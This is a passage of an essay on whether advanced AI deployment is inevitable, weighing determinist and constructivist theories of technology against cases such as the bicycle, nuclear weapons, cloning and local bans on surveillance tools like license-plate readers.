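# Is advanced AI deployment inevitable? The evidence from surveillance technologies that were restricted, delayed or changed

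## What does it mean to call a technology inevitable?

To call a technology inevitable is to say that people will build it, or have to live with it, whatever any of them decides. Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, notes that people have said the same of the printing press and the automobile. In recent years they have said it mostly of artificial intelligence (AI). Many developers, investors and legislators believe that capable AI systems are coming and that it is sensible to prepare for them.

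If nothing can prevent capable AI, then a law against it is futile, and a careful company that holds back only loses its place to a careless one. But if it can be prevented, then building and using these systems is a choice, and the people who make that choice owe everyone else an explanation.

The claim that a technology is inevitable comes up in the places where people decide what to do about it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

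*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays by the heads of two AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It finds that both treat artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do) as the next step on a path humanity was already following. Yet Altman describes that path as "paved with compute, energy, and human will", which suggests that AGI depends partly on human choice and so could be prevented. Critics of the industry can talk this way too. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) finds similar language in a 2025 lecture by Senator Bernie Sanders, who described AI as a force acting on Americans from outside.

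Eisikovits points out that companies selling AI gain when customers think they have no alternative. This is a good reason to scrutinize the claim that AI is inevitable, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

### Advanced AI, surveillance technology and deployment

Advanced AI, or capable AI, means general-purpose systems that can do a large share of skilled human work, including systems more capable than today's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, contrasts general-purpose systems with software built for one function. A general-purpose system learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write code, summarize a contract or plan a trip. A program that only reads license plates is not general-purpose, even if it learned to read them by similar methods.

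Surveillance technology is any tool for collecting, storing or searching information about who people are, where they go and what they do, usually without asking each of them. It includes government programs that gather phone or internet records, software that scans the contents of phones, and facial recognition, which identifies or verifies a person by comparing an image of a face with stored images. It also includes license-plate readers, which use cameras to record passing plates and let police look up where a car has been.

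Developing a technology means making a working system, and deploying it means using it on or among people. A city that forbids its police to use facial recognition has prevented a deployment, but the company that makes the software can keep improving it.

Deployment is harder to define for AI, because a company can use a model internally long before any customer sees it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as internal deployment. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of California's law on large AI developers, has a narrower definition, under which to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, unless that party mainly helps to develop or evaluate it. The law separately requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find from using their models internally. A model used only inside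 the company that made it is therefore deployed under the first definition but not the second. A claim that deployment is inevitable, or that a law has prevented it, is unclear without a stated definition.

A few proposals target development too. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced a bill on September 3, 2026 that would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines such AI as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the sponsors unveiled the legislation on September 23. Sanders had spoken of AI as an outside force, but he evidently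 thought Congress could stop part of it.

### Five claims in one word

In its weakest sense, calling a technology "inevitable" means that someone, somewhere, will eventually build it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put this idea more carefully in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His Technological Completion Conjecture holds that, so long as research and development do not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that as general knowledge advances, even a neglected capability becomes so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

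Bostrom also says the conjecture would be false if physics allowed a capability that stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if people could develop a technology but never did, although research continued. A century without the technology would make the conjecture look less plausible, but nobody could confirm that the technology would never arrive. This makes the claim very safe and not much use to anyone deciding what to do this year. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not mean using it in any particular way, or using it at all.

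A second claim is that the technology will come soon. *On Inevitability* (2026), an essay on superintelligence, objects that the word "inevitable" sets no time limit, so a speaker can start with what is plausible in a million years and end with what we should build today. The essay proposes adding a number, so that a technology is "5-inevitable" if it must arrive within five years. That claim can be checked, because it is wrong if five years pass without the technology arriving. Much of the disagreement about AI is over this number. Fisher (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argues that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree less about the machines than about the right time frame for prediction, the path they assume technology follows, and whether non-biological intelligence is possible.

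Third, a speaker may mean that the technology will be in wide use. A working product that few people use counts against this claim. The technology writer Kevin Kelly gives an example in *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, an essay on The Technium. AT&T showed a working video telephone at the 1964 World's Fair in New York and then installed commercial versions in phone booths in the city. At its peak the Picturephone had about 500 paying subscribers, and the company dropped it after ten years for lack of interest. Some 45 years after the fair, Kelly thought that video calls were still uncommon, but they are ordinary now. An observer could fairly have called the prediction of wide use wrong in 1975 and could call it right but decades late today, which suggests that this claim also needs a time frame.

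The fourth claim is that the technology will take one particular form. Kelly thinks that telephones were inevitable but the iPhone was not. He also thinks that electrification was bound to happen, but that engineers could have chosen other voltages and owners could have run the networks for profit or without it. If two places get the same service from differently designed systems, that is evidence against this claim. It is the easiest of the five to refute, but it may matter most to the people who live with the technology. A plate reader, for example, can be designed to delete every plate not on a wanted list within minutes, or to keep them all for years.

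The most sweeping claim is that no country or firm can opt out. Eisikovits finds it in several fields. Companies hear that they will fall behind without AI, teachers hear that their students will not find jobs, and governments hear that China and Russia are already arming themselves with AI. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, gave the reasoning in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that a group can ignore a new technology until a rival gains an advantage from it, but must then adopt it too or lose its resources to the rival.

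A country or firm that stays out without suffering serious harm would be evidence against this. Staying out for a while is not quite enough, as Dafoe's own example shows. In the seventeenth century, Japan's rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and the country did largely without firearms for about 200 years. Then in 1853 an American naval commander, Matthew Perry, arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. One can read this as proof that nobody opts out forever, or as two centuries of opting out, which is longer than any AI policy is likely to need. The two readings differ over how long a refusal must last to count as evidence against inevitability.

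Keeping the claims apart helps explain the Senate testimony that Leach finds contradictory, in which industry witnesses called AI unstoppable and also warned that heavy regulation would stall it. The two statements cannot both be true of the same thing, but a witness could consistently believe that somebody will build advanced AI and that American law could determine whether an American company does. That witness could not also say that American law makes no difference.

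### One refusal and what can follow it

In an invented case, the town of Alder votes against installing license-plate readers. A month later Birch, the next town along the road, installs the same system.

Alder's refusal refutes the claim that no town can opt out, at least for as long as the refusal lasts. It does not affect the claim that someone would build the cameras, since they were on sale before the vote. Two towns are too few to settle whether the cameras would come into wide use, which would require counting several hundred others. Someone who says "it was inevitable" after Birch's decision and someone who says "it wasn't" after Alder's can both be right, because they are talking about different claims.

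Alder's vote is an act of restraint, meaning a decision not to build or use a technology, or to delay or limit doing so, even though someone has reason to go ahead. Such decisions have five main outcomes.

- **Stopped:** use ends or never begins, and nothing else takes over the job. Alder has no cameras and its police have no other way to search for where a car has been.
- **Delayed:** the technology arrives, but later than it otherwise would have. Alder buys the cameras after the next election.
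- **Narrowed:** the technology is in use for fewer purposes, in fewer places or on fewer people. Alder's police may search the records for stolen cars and for nothing else.
- **Redesigned:** the system itself changes. The supplier sells Alder a version that deletes most records within minutes.
- **Displaced:** the same function continues through another supplier, agency or place after the first user gives it up. Alder's police ask Birch's police to run their searches.

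One case can show several of these outcomes. If Alder waits three years and then buys the version that deletes its records, the technology has been both delayed and redesigned. The classification can also change over time, since a technology that looks stopped this year may turn out to have been delayed. Displacement is the easiest outcome to miss because it looks exactly like a stop in the minutes of Alder's council, even though a driver who passes through Birch every morning leaves much the same trail as before. Sanders and Casar seem to have had displacement in mind, because their bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements against superintelligence everywhere else.

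### Likely, profitable and already under way

People often start by calling a technology something weaker, most often "likely", and end up calling it "inevitable". A forecaster who gives deployment a 95 percent chance has already guessed what everyone will choose to do, and may be that confident only because no one seems about to object. Calling deployment inevitable means that objecting would change nothing. Blumenthal's remark about a pause was a forecast, and an unusual one, because as chairman of the subcommittee he was one of the people who could affect whether it came true.

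Being profitable doesn't make a technology inevitable either. Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable* describes the usual reply to anyone who questions building AGI, which is that it is too useful not to build, and if we don't, someone else will. Usefulness explains why many people will try, but it doesn't guarantee that they will succeed against laws, courts or public opposition. *On Inevitability* cites nuclear power as a valuable technology that societies gave up. It overstates the case by calling nuclear power effectively illegal everywhere, since China is steadily building reactors. But Germany did close its last reactors in 2023, while they were producing electricity that people paid for.

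"Inevitable" can mean "already under way", which is what people mean when they say the genie is out of the bottle. Dally argued that anyone can obtain the published algorithms and send AI software around the world at the press of a button. That is a strong reason to doubt that anyone can recall software already released, but a weak reason to think that nobody can prevent the training of a larger model next year or keep an existing one out of a courtroom. Eisikovits draws a comparison with smartphones, which had come to seem a fact of life well before American school districts began to ban them from schools. The bans restricted where people could use phones but did not eliminate them.

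Predicting transformative AI, unlike predicting a sunrise, can influence the outcome. Fisher observes that belief in transformative AI itself creates pressure to develop it first. Companies and governments that think the technology is coming regardless have a reason to hurry, and their hurry then looks like evidence that it was inevitable.

### Why surveillance makes a useful test

Surveillance technology is a hard test of the claim that people can restrain a technology. Police forces, intelligence agencies and large companies want it and can pay for it, and it often works. By contrast, AT&T gave up the Picturephone because hardly anyone wanted one, so its failure doesn't show whether people can refuse something that powerful buyers want. Surveillance also spreads quickly, since much of it is software added to existing cameras, phones and databases. People have fought over it publicly, through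 council votes, lawsuits and canceled contracts, so we can date a refusal and check what the police or the company did the following year.

The evidence is biased toward programs that provoked opposition, because they leave more records than programs that were introduced quietly. These cases can show that restraint happens and what made it last or fail, but they are a poor guide to how often anyone attempts it.

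## What do determinist and constructivist theories of technology claim?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Constructivism is the view that social groups, institutions and conflicts decide which technologies people build and what form they take. If a city bans facial recognition, a determinist will expect the ban to fail eventually, while a constructivist will ask who fought for and against it. Hardly any scholars hold either view in its pure form, and the best-known determinist essay makes large concessions to the other side.

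### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) began with Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill brings a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. He read this as two claims, one about the order in which technologies appear and one about what they do to a society.

Heilbroner thought Marx was right about the order in which technologies develop. He argued that a society cannot reach the steam-mill before it has mastered the hand-mill, or nuclear power before it has lived with electricity. He gave three pieces of evidence. First, different inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, as if working at a common frontier of knowledge. Second, technology seems to make no great leaps. For example, nobody was trying to get power from the atom in 1700. Third, scientists can say in general terms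 what people will be able to do 25 or even 50 years ahead, which would be odd if inventions arrived at random.

He also explained why there should be an order. People cannot build what they don't understand, and they also need the industry to build it. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but it was only a toy. In the eighteenth century, James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder. A steam industry needed metalworkers who could cast large cylinders accurately, other industries that could adapt their products to the engine, and enough accumulated capital to pay for the work.

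Heilbroner said that this made his hypothesis plausible but did not prove it. One of his footnotes suggests a limit to the hypothesis. In it, he quotes S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Gilfillan argued that inventions with the same function arrive in groups, so something must cause them. But his list also shows that once a function becomes possible, people may have many ways to perform it, so the order of technologies could be fixed even if their form is not.

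Heilbroner was more guarded about what technology does to society. Steam-driven factories needed workers who arrived at set hours and managers to supervise them, but the Soviet Union ran similar factories without capitalists. Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters, although engineers had credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices. He settled for "soft determinism", a term from the philosopher William James. In his version, technology strongly affects how people organize production, but a forecaster who knew the machines of the future could not describe its politics.

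Heilbroner also thought that societies steer technology. French and then English makers introduced interchangeable parts, but the method didn't catch on in either country because it lacked government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labor was expensive. Heilbroner concluded that technology looks like an outside force mainly in a certain period of history, when markets spread inventions quickly and the public bodies that might guide them are still weak. He wrote that the problem would last until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967, so his essay doesn't support the claim that laws are futile.

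### Ellul, Winner and three meanings of determinism

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, whether it is a machine, a filing system or a management routine. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, he argued that once calculation has shown one method to be the most efficient, nobody really chooses it, any more than people choose whether four is greater than three. For example, if a police chief compares two ways of finding stolen cars and cameras find more cars per dollar, any reason to reject the cameras has to come from outside the calculation.

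*Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) examines the idea that technology has escaped human control. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, thinks critics often misread Ellul and Winner as believers in a law of history. On Dotson's account, both held that technology escapes control because societies leave decisions about it to innovators, businesses and markets and stop asking political questions about those decisions. If so, societies can change this by asking those questions again.

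The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three ideas called determinism. *Nomological* determinism holds that technology develops and changes society according to something like laws of nature, regardless of what people value or decide. *Normative* determinism holds that technology gets out of control when a society accepts efficiency and productivity as its only standards. The *unintended consequences* account holds that people do make choices but cannot foresee the results, so they end up with outcomes nobody chose.

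Only nomological determinism rules out a lasting refusal of a technology. Under the normative account, a city council that insists on discussing privacy has already begun to escape determinism. The unintended-consequences account also allows the council to refuse a technology, though the council may be surprised by what follows.

Dotson doubts that any scholar of technology holds the nomological view, a strict rule that people will build whatever they can build. If the rule were true, every feasible invention would appear, but many promising ones have failed. The view is common outside universities. Technology and Society quotes a later essay in which Winner observed that scholars talk of branching points and negotiation, while almost everyone else believes that people must scramble to catch up with developments beyond their judgment.

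Dotson argues that this belief can make itself true. In the mid-twentieth century, advocates of industrial farming in the United States promoted it as "agribusiness", as if it were simply the next stage of agriculture. The idea helped justify government policies that favored large corporate farms, and those policies made industrial farming dominant. Officials who think their job is to help people adapt to technology will not try to direct it. If a technology spreads without resistance, we cannot tell from that alone whether people had no choice or only thought they had none.

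### How the bicycle got its shape

The main constructivist text is *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), by the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. They borrowed a rule from the sociology of science that true and false beliefs should be explained in the same way. Applied to machines, the rule means that a historian may not say a design won because it worked, since whether it worked, and for whom, is part of what needs explaining.

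Pinch and Bijker use the example of the bicycle, whose development they argue looks like a straight line only in hindsight. The usual history runs from the early "boneshaker" through the penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel, to the modern machine with two wheels of similar size. In the 1880s, people saw many serious rival designs. The Xtraordinary of 1878 and the Facile of 1879 now look like curiosities, but manufacturers did sell some of these safer high-wheelers. Lawson's Bicyclette, which the usual history treats as an important step toward the modern bicycle, was a commercial failure.

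The analysis starts with the *relevant social groups*, which are sets of people who attach the same meaning to an object. For the penny-farthing, these included its makers, the athletic young men who rode it, and women, who were not supposed to ride it. In 1885 a magazine advice column assured a young lady that riding a bicycle was "not in itself sinful" and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. The "anti-cyclists" also count as a relevant group, although they never wanted a bicycle. A clergyman, L. Meadows White, reported that people had thrown stones at him and pushed sticks into his wheels.

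These groups saw different things in the same object, which Pinch and Bijker call *interpretive flexibility*. The danger of falling from a great height was part of the appeal for the young men, but it was the reason many women and older riders did not ride. Designers therefore had a different problem to solve for each group, and an improvement for one group could be pointless to another. UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university teaching notes, gives the air-filled tire as an example. John Dunlop thought it was the best cure for vibration, but it was ugly and awkward to engineer, and sport cyclists did not care about vibration.

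The argument ends in *closure*, when the groups stop disagreeing and one design becomes "the bicycle". This can happen without anyone solving the original problem. Makers can advertise a machine as safe until people accept that it is, which Pinch and Bijker call rhetorical closure. People can also redefine the problem. Dunlop meant the air tire to cure vibration, but sport cyclists adopted it because it turned out to be faster. By UMSL's dating, riders took the air tire and the diamond-shaped frame for granted after 1898.

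A license-plate reader could go through the same stages. Detectives may see it as an investigative tool, while a driver may see it as a record of visits to a clinic. A promise to delete the records after 30 days might settle their dispute, or it might only persuade them that the problem is solved, which is called rhetorical closure.

Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, explain that in this approach the technical facts always leave room for several designs, so the final design could have been different. The bicycle is good evidence for that, but much weaker evidence that people might have ended up with no bicycle, since all the competing designs were bicycles of some kind. Of the five inevitability claims, the bicycle case counts against the claim that a technology must take one particular form, but does little to weaken the claim that someone will build it.

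### The objection about power and consequences

Winner became a sharp critic of constructivism. In his earlier essay *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, he welcomed attention to social causes as an antidote to "naive technological determinism", though he also thought that machines themselves could have political qualities. But in 1993, in *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, he charged constructivists with "almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". He objected that they explained why one design had won but not how it then changed people's lives.

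Winner also complained that constructivists pay too little attention to power, and especially to people who never get a say. Their method makes such people easy to miss, because *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* advises researchers to find the relevant groups by looking for actors who mention the object. Many drivers do not know that a camera has recorded their plates, so they never mention the camera, and a researcher who followed this advice too literally would leave them out.

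Constructivists have several replies. Pinch and Bijker did include women and anti-cyclists among the relevant social groups, though neither were customers for the penny-farthing. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* argues that constructivist models do explain how technology affects society, though often only implicitly. On power, Klein and Kleinman accept that the original approach concentrates on the actions of groups, and they add social structure to it. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* also finds that constructivists have treated the wider social context as a separate last stage of analysis and said too little about who the groups are.

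These repairs seem workable, but they change the theory. If one group has most of the money and legal authority, the outcome depends more on who can impose an interpretation of a machine than on how people interpret it. This focus on power is close to what Winner asked for, and it is probably the right place to start in a dispute between a police department and the drivers it records.

### Why the age of a technology matters

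The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power systems, thought each theory was right about a different period in a technology's life. A young system is open to influence from outside. As it grows, it gains trained staff, suppliers, debts and customers who depend on it, and then it begins to shape its surroundings. Hughes called this *technological momentum*. One of his examples is the dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, which the US government began during the First World War to power the production of nitrogen compounds for explosives. The war ended before the plants were finished, and the government had to look for another use for the very large dam.

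In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe offers American cities as another example. Planners spread them out to suit the car, and it is now hard to give them a dense, walkable center. But he suspects scholars exaggerate such stories. He argues that some technologies were more practical than their rivals and would probably have won even if people had invested early in something else.

David Collingridge described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission on the motor car worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. It could have asked for almost any rule, but it had no way to foresee the traffic of the 1970s. Collingridge advised choosing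 technologies that people can correct later and keeping alternatives available.

A police department that is testing six cameras can send them back. Once it has a five-year contract and a hundred other departments search its records, many people will object to ending the program. By then, opponents of the program may also have their first proof of misuse.

### Dafoe and competitive selection

Dafoe's 2015 paper on technological determinism grew out of his doctoral studies at Cornell, which he began hoping to explain long-run patterns in history. His department was a center of constructivism, and he recalls in the 80,000 Hours interview that people there told him determinism was a "critic's term", a straw man that no serious scholar defended.

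Dafoe thinks the label "determinism" acquired this use because of how the field developed. Writers such as Ellul and Winner had described technology almost as if it were an agent with its own will. The next generation of scholars studied particular inventions closely and found only people, with their interests, ideas and quarrels. They were right that there was no such agent, but Dafoe argues that they then used the label to dismiss other claims that deserved an answer, including the claim that technology limits which ways of life can survive.

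Dafoe distinguishes several determinist claims. The mildest is *technological politics*, the idea that people can build their political aims into physical things. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Other claims concern momentum and unintended consequences. The most ambitious are about long-run trends that nobody seems to control, such as the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. A scholar can accept some of these claims and reject others, and much of the dispute came from treating them as one doctrine.

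Whether determinism or constructivism fits better depends mostly on scale, in Dafoe's view. Researchers who study single decisions tend to find that individuals and ideas matter, while those who compare whole societies over centuries tend to find regular patterns. He compares them to scientists studying water. Some attribute ripples to wind or thrown stones, while another claims that the water rises whenever the Moon is overhead. The others can reasonably ask how the Moon could move water, but they would be wrong to dismiss the claim merely because nobody has explained it yet.

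Dafoe attributes the long-run patterns to military and economic competition. In this process, called *competitive selection*, groups that adopt a powerful technology outcompete, absorb or are copied by those that do not. The constraints come in layers. An inventor at a workbench can build whatever seems interesting, but spreading the invention takes money and means competing in a market. A society that does well in the market may still have to face a stronger army, and one with a strong army may still exhaust its environment. People choose freely until they run into the next constraint, so Dafoe can treat constructivist accounts as special cases of a broader theory of selection.

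Dafoe uses British electricity as an example. Hughes had found that Britain kept many small local power systems, which suited a taste for local government, until they became too expensive. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament legislated for a national grid in 1926, after the First World War had exposed the weaknesses of local supply. Either way, people kept the system they preferred for as long as they could afford it. Japan could do without firearms for so long partly because it was an island. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom to give them up.

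Competition can influence choices before anyone is defeated. Aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels instead of crashing planes, and governments copy a rival's weapon before there is a war. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection. This idea makes his theory more realistic but harder to test. A city that buys cameras because its neighbors have them may be avoiding a real loss, or it may be following a fashion. Dafoe concedes that ideology could explain such behavior equally well. Unless somebody separately measures the advantage a technology gives, almost any adoption can look like the result of competition.

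Samuel Bagg has a more general doubt about Darwinian explanations in social science. He thinks some version of the theory is probably true of societies, but denies that social scientists must therefore greatly change how they work. Wiblin objected, more practically, that Britain does not settle its housing policy by asking whether France might invade. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a great deal, but replied that warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics.

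### What each theory predicts about a partial ban

Suppose a surveillance technology works and police want it, but some cities ban it while others do not. A nomological determinist should expect the bans to fail or lose their effect as the technology gets cheaper, whoever campaigned for them. A ban that survives for many years where the police could easily afford the system would count against this view. It would be only weak evidence against Heilbroner, who described the broad order in which productive technologies develop and did not claim that every town must use each one.

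If Ellul and Winner are right, we would expect cities to keep their cameras where officials discussed only costs and solved crimes, and to be more likely to remove them where officials also had to answer questions about privacy or abuse. If cities decided the same way regardless of what officials discussed, that would be evidence against this account.

Constructivists should expect lasting differences between cities. One city might ban the cameras, another might keep records for a few minutes, and a third might keep them for years, depending on which groups organized and how they defined the problem. It would be evidence against constructivism if cities with very different politics all ended up with the same system on the same terms.

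In Hughes's theory, the timing of a ban is crucial because a ban passed before the police have bought the technology should hold better than one that requires them to dismantle a large network. Collingridge's dilemma suggests early bans will be rare, because most people object only after they have seen some harm.

Dafoe's theory of competitive selection implies that restraint should last longer in local policing than in national security. A police department can survive without plate readers, and the pressure to adopt them is indirect, coming through crime figures, elections and salespeople. An intelligence agency that faces a foreign rival is under much more pressure. The theory also implies that restraint should fail after a visible loss, such as an attack that people blame on missing data. Competition would be a poor explanation if local bans collapsed although nobody could point to any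 harm from them, or if a country went without a useful tool for decades while its rivals gained from using it.

Displacement is the hardest outcome to count as evidence for either theory. If Alder's police borrow Birch's cameras, a determinist can say that the searches continued despite the ban, while a constructivist can say that the ban changed who may search and whose permission they need. Judging between these accounts requires knowing how many searches Alder's police still make a year after the ban and what they must now do to get one.

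## How strong is the argument that capable AI will be built whatever anyone decides?

Few scholars believe that people will build whatever they can, but three entrepreneurs, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), come close. In *The future of AI is already written*, they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. They say that people can put barriers in its way by banning some technologies and promoting others, but the water still reaches the valley floor. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for a job there. They profit if readers agree, so their reasoning deserves a careful check.

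Their argument has four premises.

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, so they arrive in a roughly fixed order.
2. Once the earlier inventions exist, somebody soon takes the next step, and it hardly matters who.
3. Governments can hold a technology back only if something else does the same job about as well and about as cheaply.
4. AI that can replace workers has no such substitute, and it gives large advantages quickly to those who adopt it.

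They conclude that bans and regulations may delay such AI but cannot prevent it. They make three of the five inevitability claims: that someone will build the technology, that it will come into wide use and that no country can opt out. They do not give a date.

### Does technology have a fixed order?

Barnett and colleagues, like Heilbroner, argue that technology develops in a fixed sequence. They call it the "tech tree" and say that people discover it rather than design it. As evidence, they point to societies that developed similar technologies and institutions without any contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec civilization had developed separately from his for more than 10,000 years, yet the Aztecs also had irrigation, cities on a rectangular grid, currency, tax officials and a standing army. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

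They also list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilizations shared. Drago (2025) points out in *Technocalvinism* that this is an awkward example for them. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals that could pull a cart. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals instead of harnessing them. The wheelbarrow is a good example, but the llamas are a weak one because Inca roads often climbed mountains by stairways.

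Drago argues that the cars in Mexico City today don't support the theory, because a theory that allows any amount of time can never be wrong. Another problem for the theory is that Spanish conquerors brought the cart to the Aztecs, who had not developed it themselves. That looks more like Dafoe's competitive selection than a fixed order of discovery, although the wheel had little to do with the conquest.

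*human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Mechanize on this premise and attributes such gaps to chance circumstances. Cornelis Drebbel built a submarine in 1620, but nobody took one into combat for more than a century and a half, because a useful submarine also needs propulsion and a supply of air. The example supports the idea well that technologies have prerequisites, but it also shows that those prerequisites can arrive very long after a working prototype.

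The economist Matt Clancy takes a middle position. According to Progress Forum's summary, he expects that a different history would have changed the timing, sequence and details of technology but produced broadly similar kinds of technology. One reason he gives is that useful inventions may be a small share of all possible ones, so inventors who start in different places find the same few. Nobody can check this directly. Kevin Kelly, who believes the paths of technology are inevitable, admits in *Progression of the Inevitable* that indisputable proof would require a time machine.

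Even when technologies have strict prerequisites, people can choose which of two available steps to take first. Drago gives the example of software for attacking computers and software for defending them. Neither has to come first: "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields." In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom proposes using this freedom to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect people, a policy called differential technological development.

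### Two inventors of the telephone

On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of an almost identical design. Ten years later, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminum. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

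It is hard to say how common multiple discovery is. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* cites a list of 150 cases from 1922 and Merton's list of 261 from 1961. But Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* points out that such lists show only that several people can have the same idea, not how often they do, because the lists don't come from a survey of all ideas. Potter reports Clancy's tentative estimates from broader studies that about 2 to 3 percent of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that an invention has perhaps an 8 percent chance of being reinvented within ten years. These low figures don't refute Merton, because people usually stop looking for a discovery once they have read about it, so we rarely learn who would have made it next.

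If Merton was right that Gray would have given the world the telephone had Bell died in 1875, then no single inventor was necessary. A different law might still have mattered, because Bell and Gray worked under the same one. American patent law offered each of them a monopoly, so both men's lawyers went to the patent office. (Roughly) Daily (2025) carries Potter's account of the lawsuit that followed, in which the companies holding the two men's rights spent millions of dollars before it ended in Bell's favor in 1879. Removing one inventor leaves the law, the customers and the other inventor in place, whereas a new law affects every inventor at once. To find out whether a ban could have stopped the telephone, we would need to look at a country that banned it.

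The same distinction applies to AI. If five companies are training similar models and one quits, the other four will probably produce much the same thing. But the case of Bell and Gray doesn't show what would happen under a rule that bound all five.

Drago thinks that individuals matter more in AI than this suggests. He says few people can advance the field, and cites Meta's reported offer of a billion dollars to one researcher, who accepted only after Meta raised it by about half. He also argues that AI is as advanced as it is because of decisions that were not the obvious way to make money. Google published the design of the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit. The best reply is that others would have made the same advances later. Barnett and colleagues estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing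 power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That gap is short, but nobody knows how long it would have been without Google's publication and the donors' money.

### Substitutes, bombs and clones

Barnett and colleagues discuss nuclear power and human cloning, two technologies that people seem to have managed to refuse. They argue that governments could restrict nuclear power because people could still heat their homes with coal, oil, gas or hydroelectric power, and that a better test is a technology with no substitute. Their example is nuclear weapons, which are so much more powerful than other weapons that many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to control them. They also note that Catholic monarchies could not control the printing press, Britain could not keep its industrial machinery from reaching other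 countries, and the United States could not contain strong encryption in the 1990s, even with the Clipper chip, which gave the government a way to decrypt calls.

They concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but they expect it would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage. Cloning has been feasible for only about one generation, so they think we can learn little from the refusal to pursue it.

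The essay's example of nuclear weapons supports its claim that someone will build a technology that offers an overwhelming military advantage, but counts against its claim that no country can opt out. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Germany and Japan could build them and have not. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. A defender of the essay can reply that Germany and Japan have a substitute because American weapons protect them. That is fair, but it means that governments can create a substitute by forming an alliance.

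Drago makes a similar point about energy. For a long time there was no good substitute for fossil fuels. Governments and investors put money into solar and wind power for years before either could compete on price, and now both can. If bans work only where substitutes exist, people who want to restrain a technology should start by developing a substitute. Drago has a commercial reason to say so, since his company, Workshop Labs, is building AI that assists individuals instead of replacing them.

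His more damaging objection, which also applies to Dafoe's theory, is that nothing can refute the premise if we judge a technology's advantage only by whether people adopted it. But sometimes we can judge the advantage separately. A cloned child takes some twenty years to grow up whether or not cloning is legal, so the claim that cloning's benefits arrive slowly does not depend on the bans. The essay needs a prediction, made in advance, that bans will fail soonest where the benefits arrive soonest. Surveillance is a fair test of that prediction because a police department can benefit from a license-plate reader in its first week.

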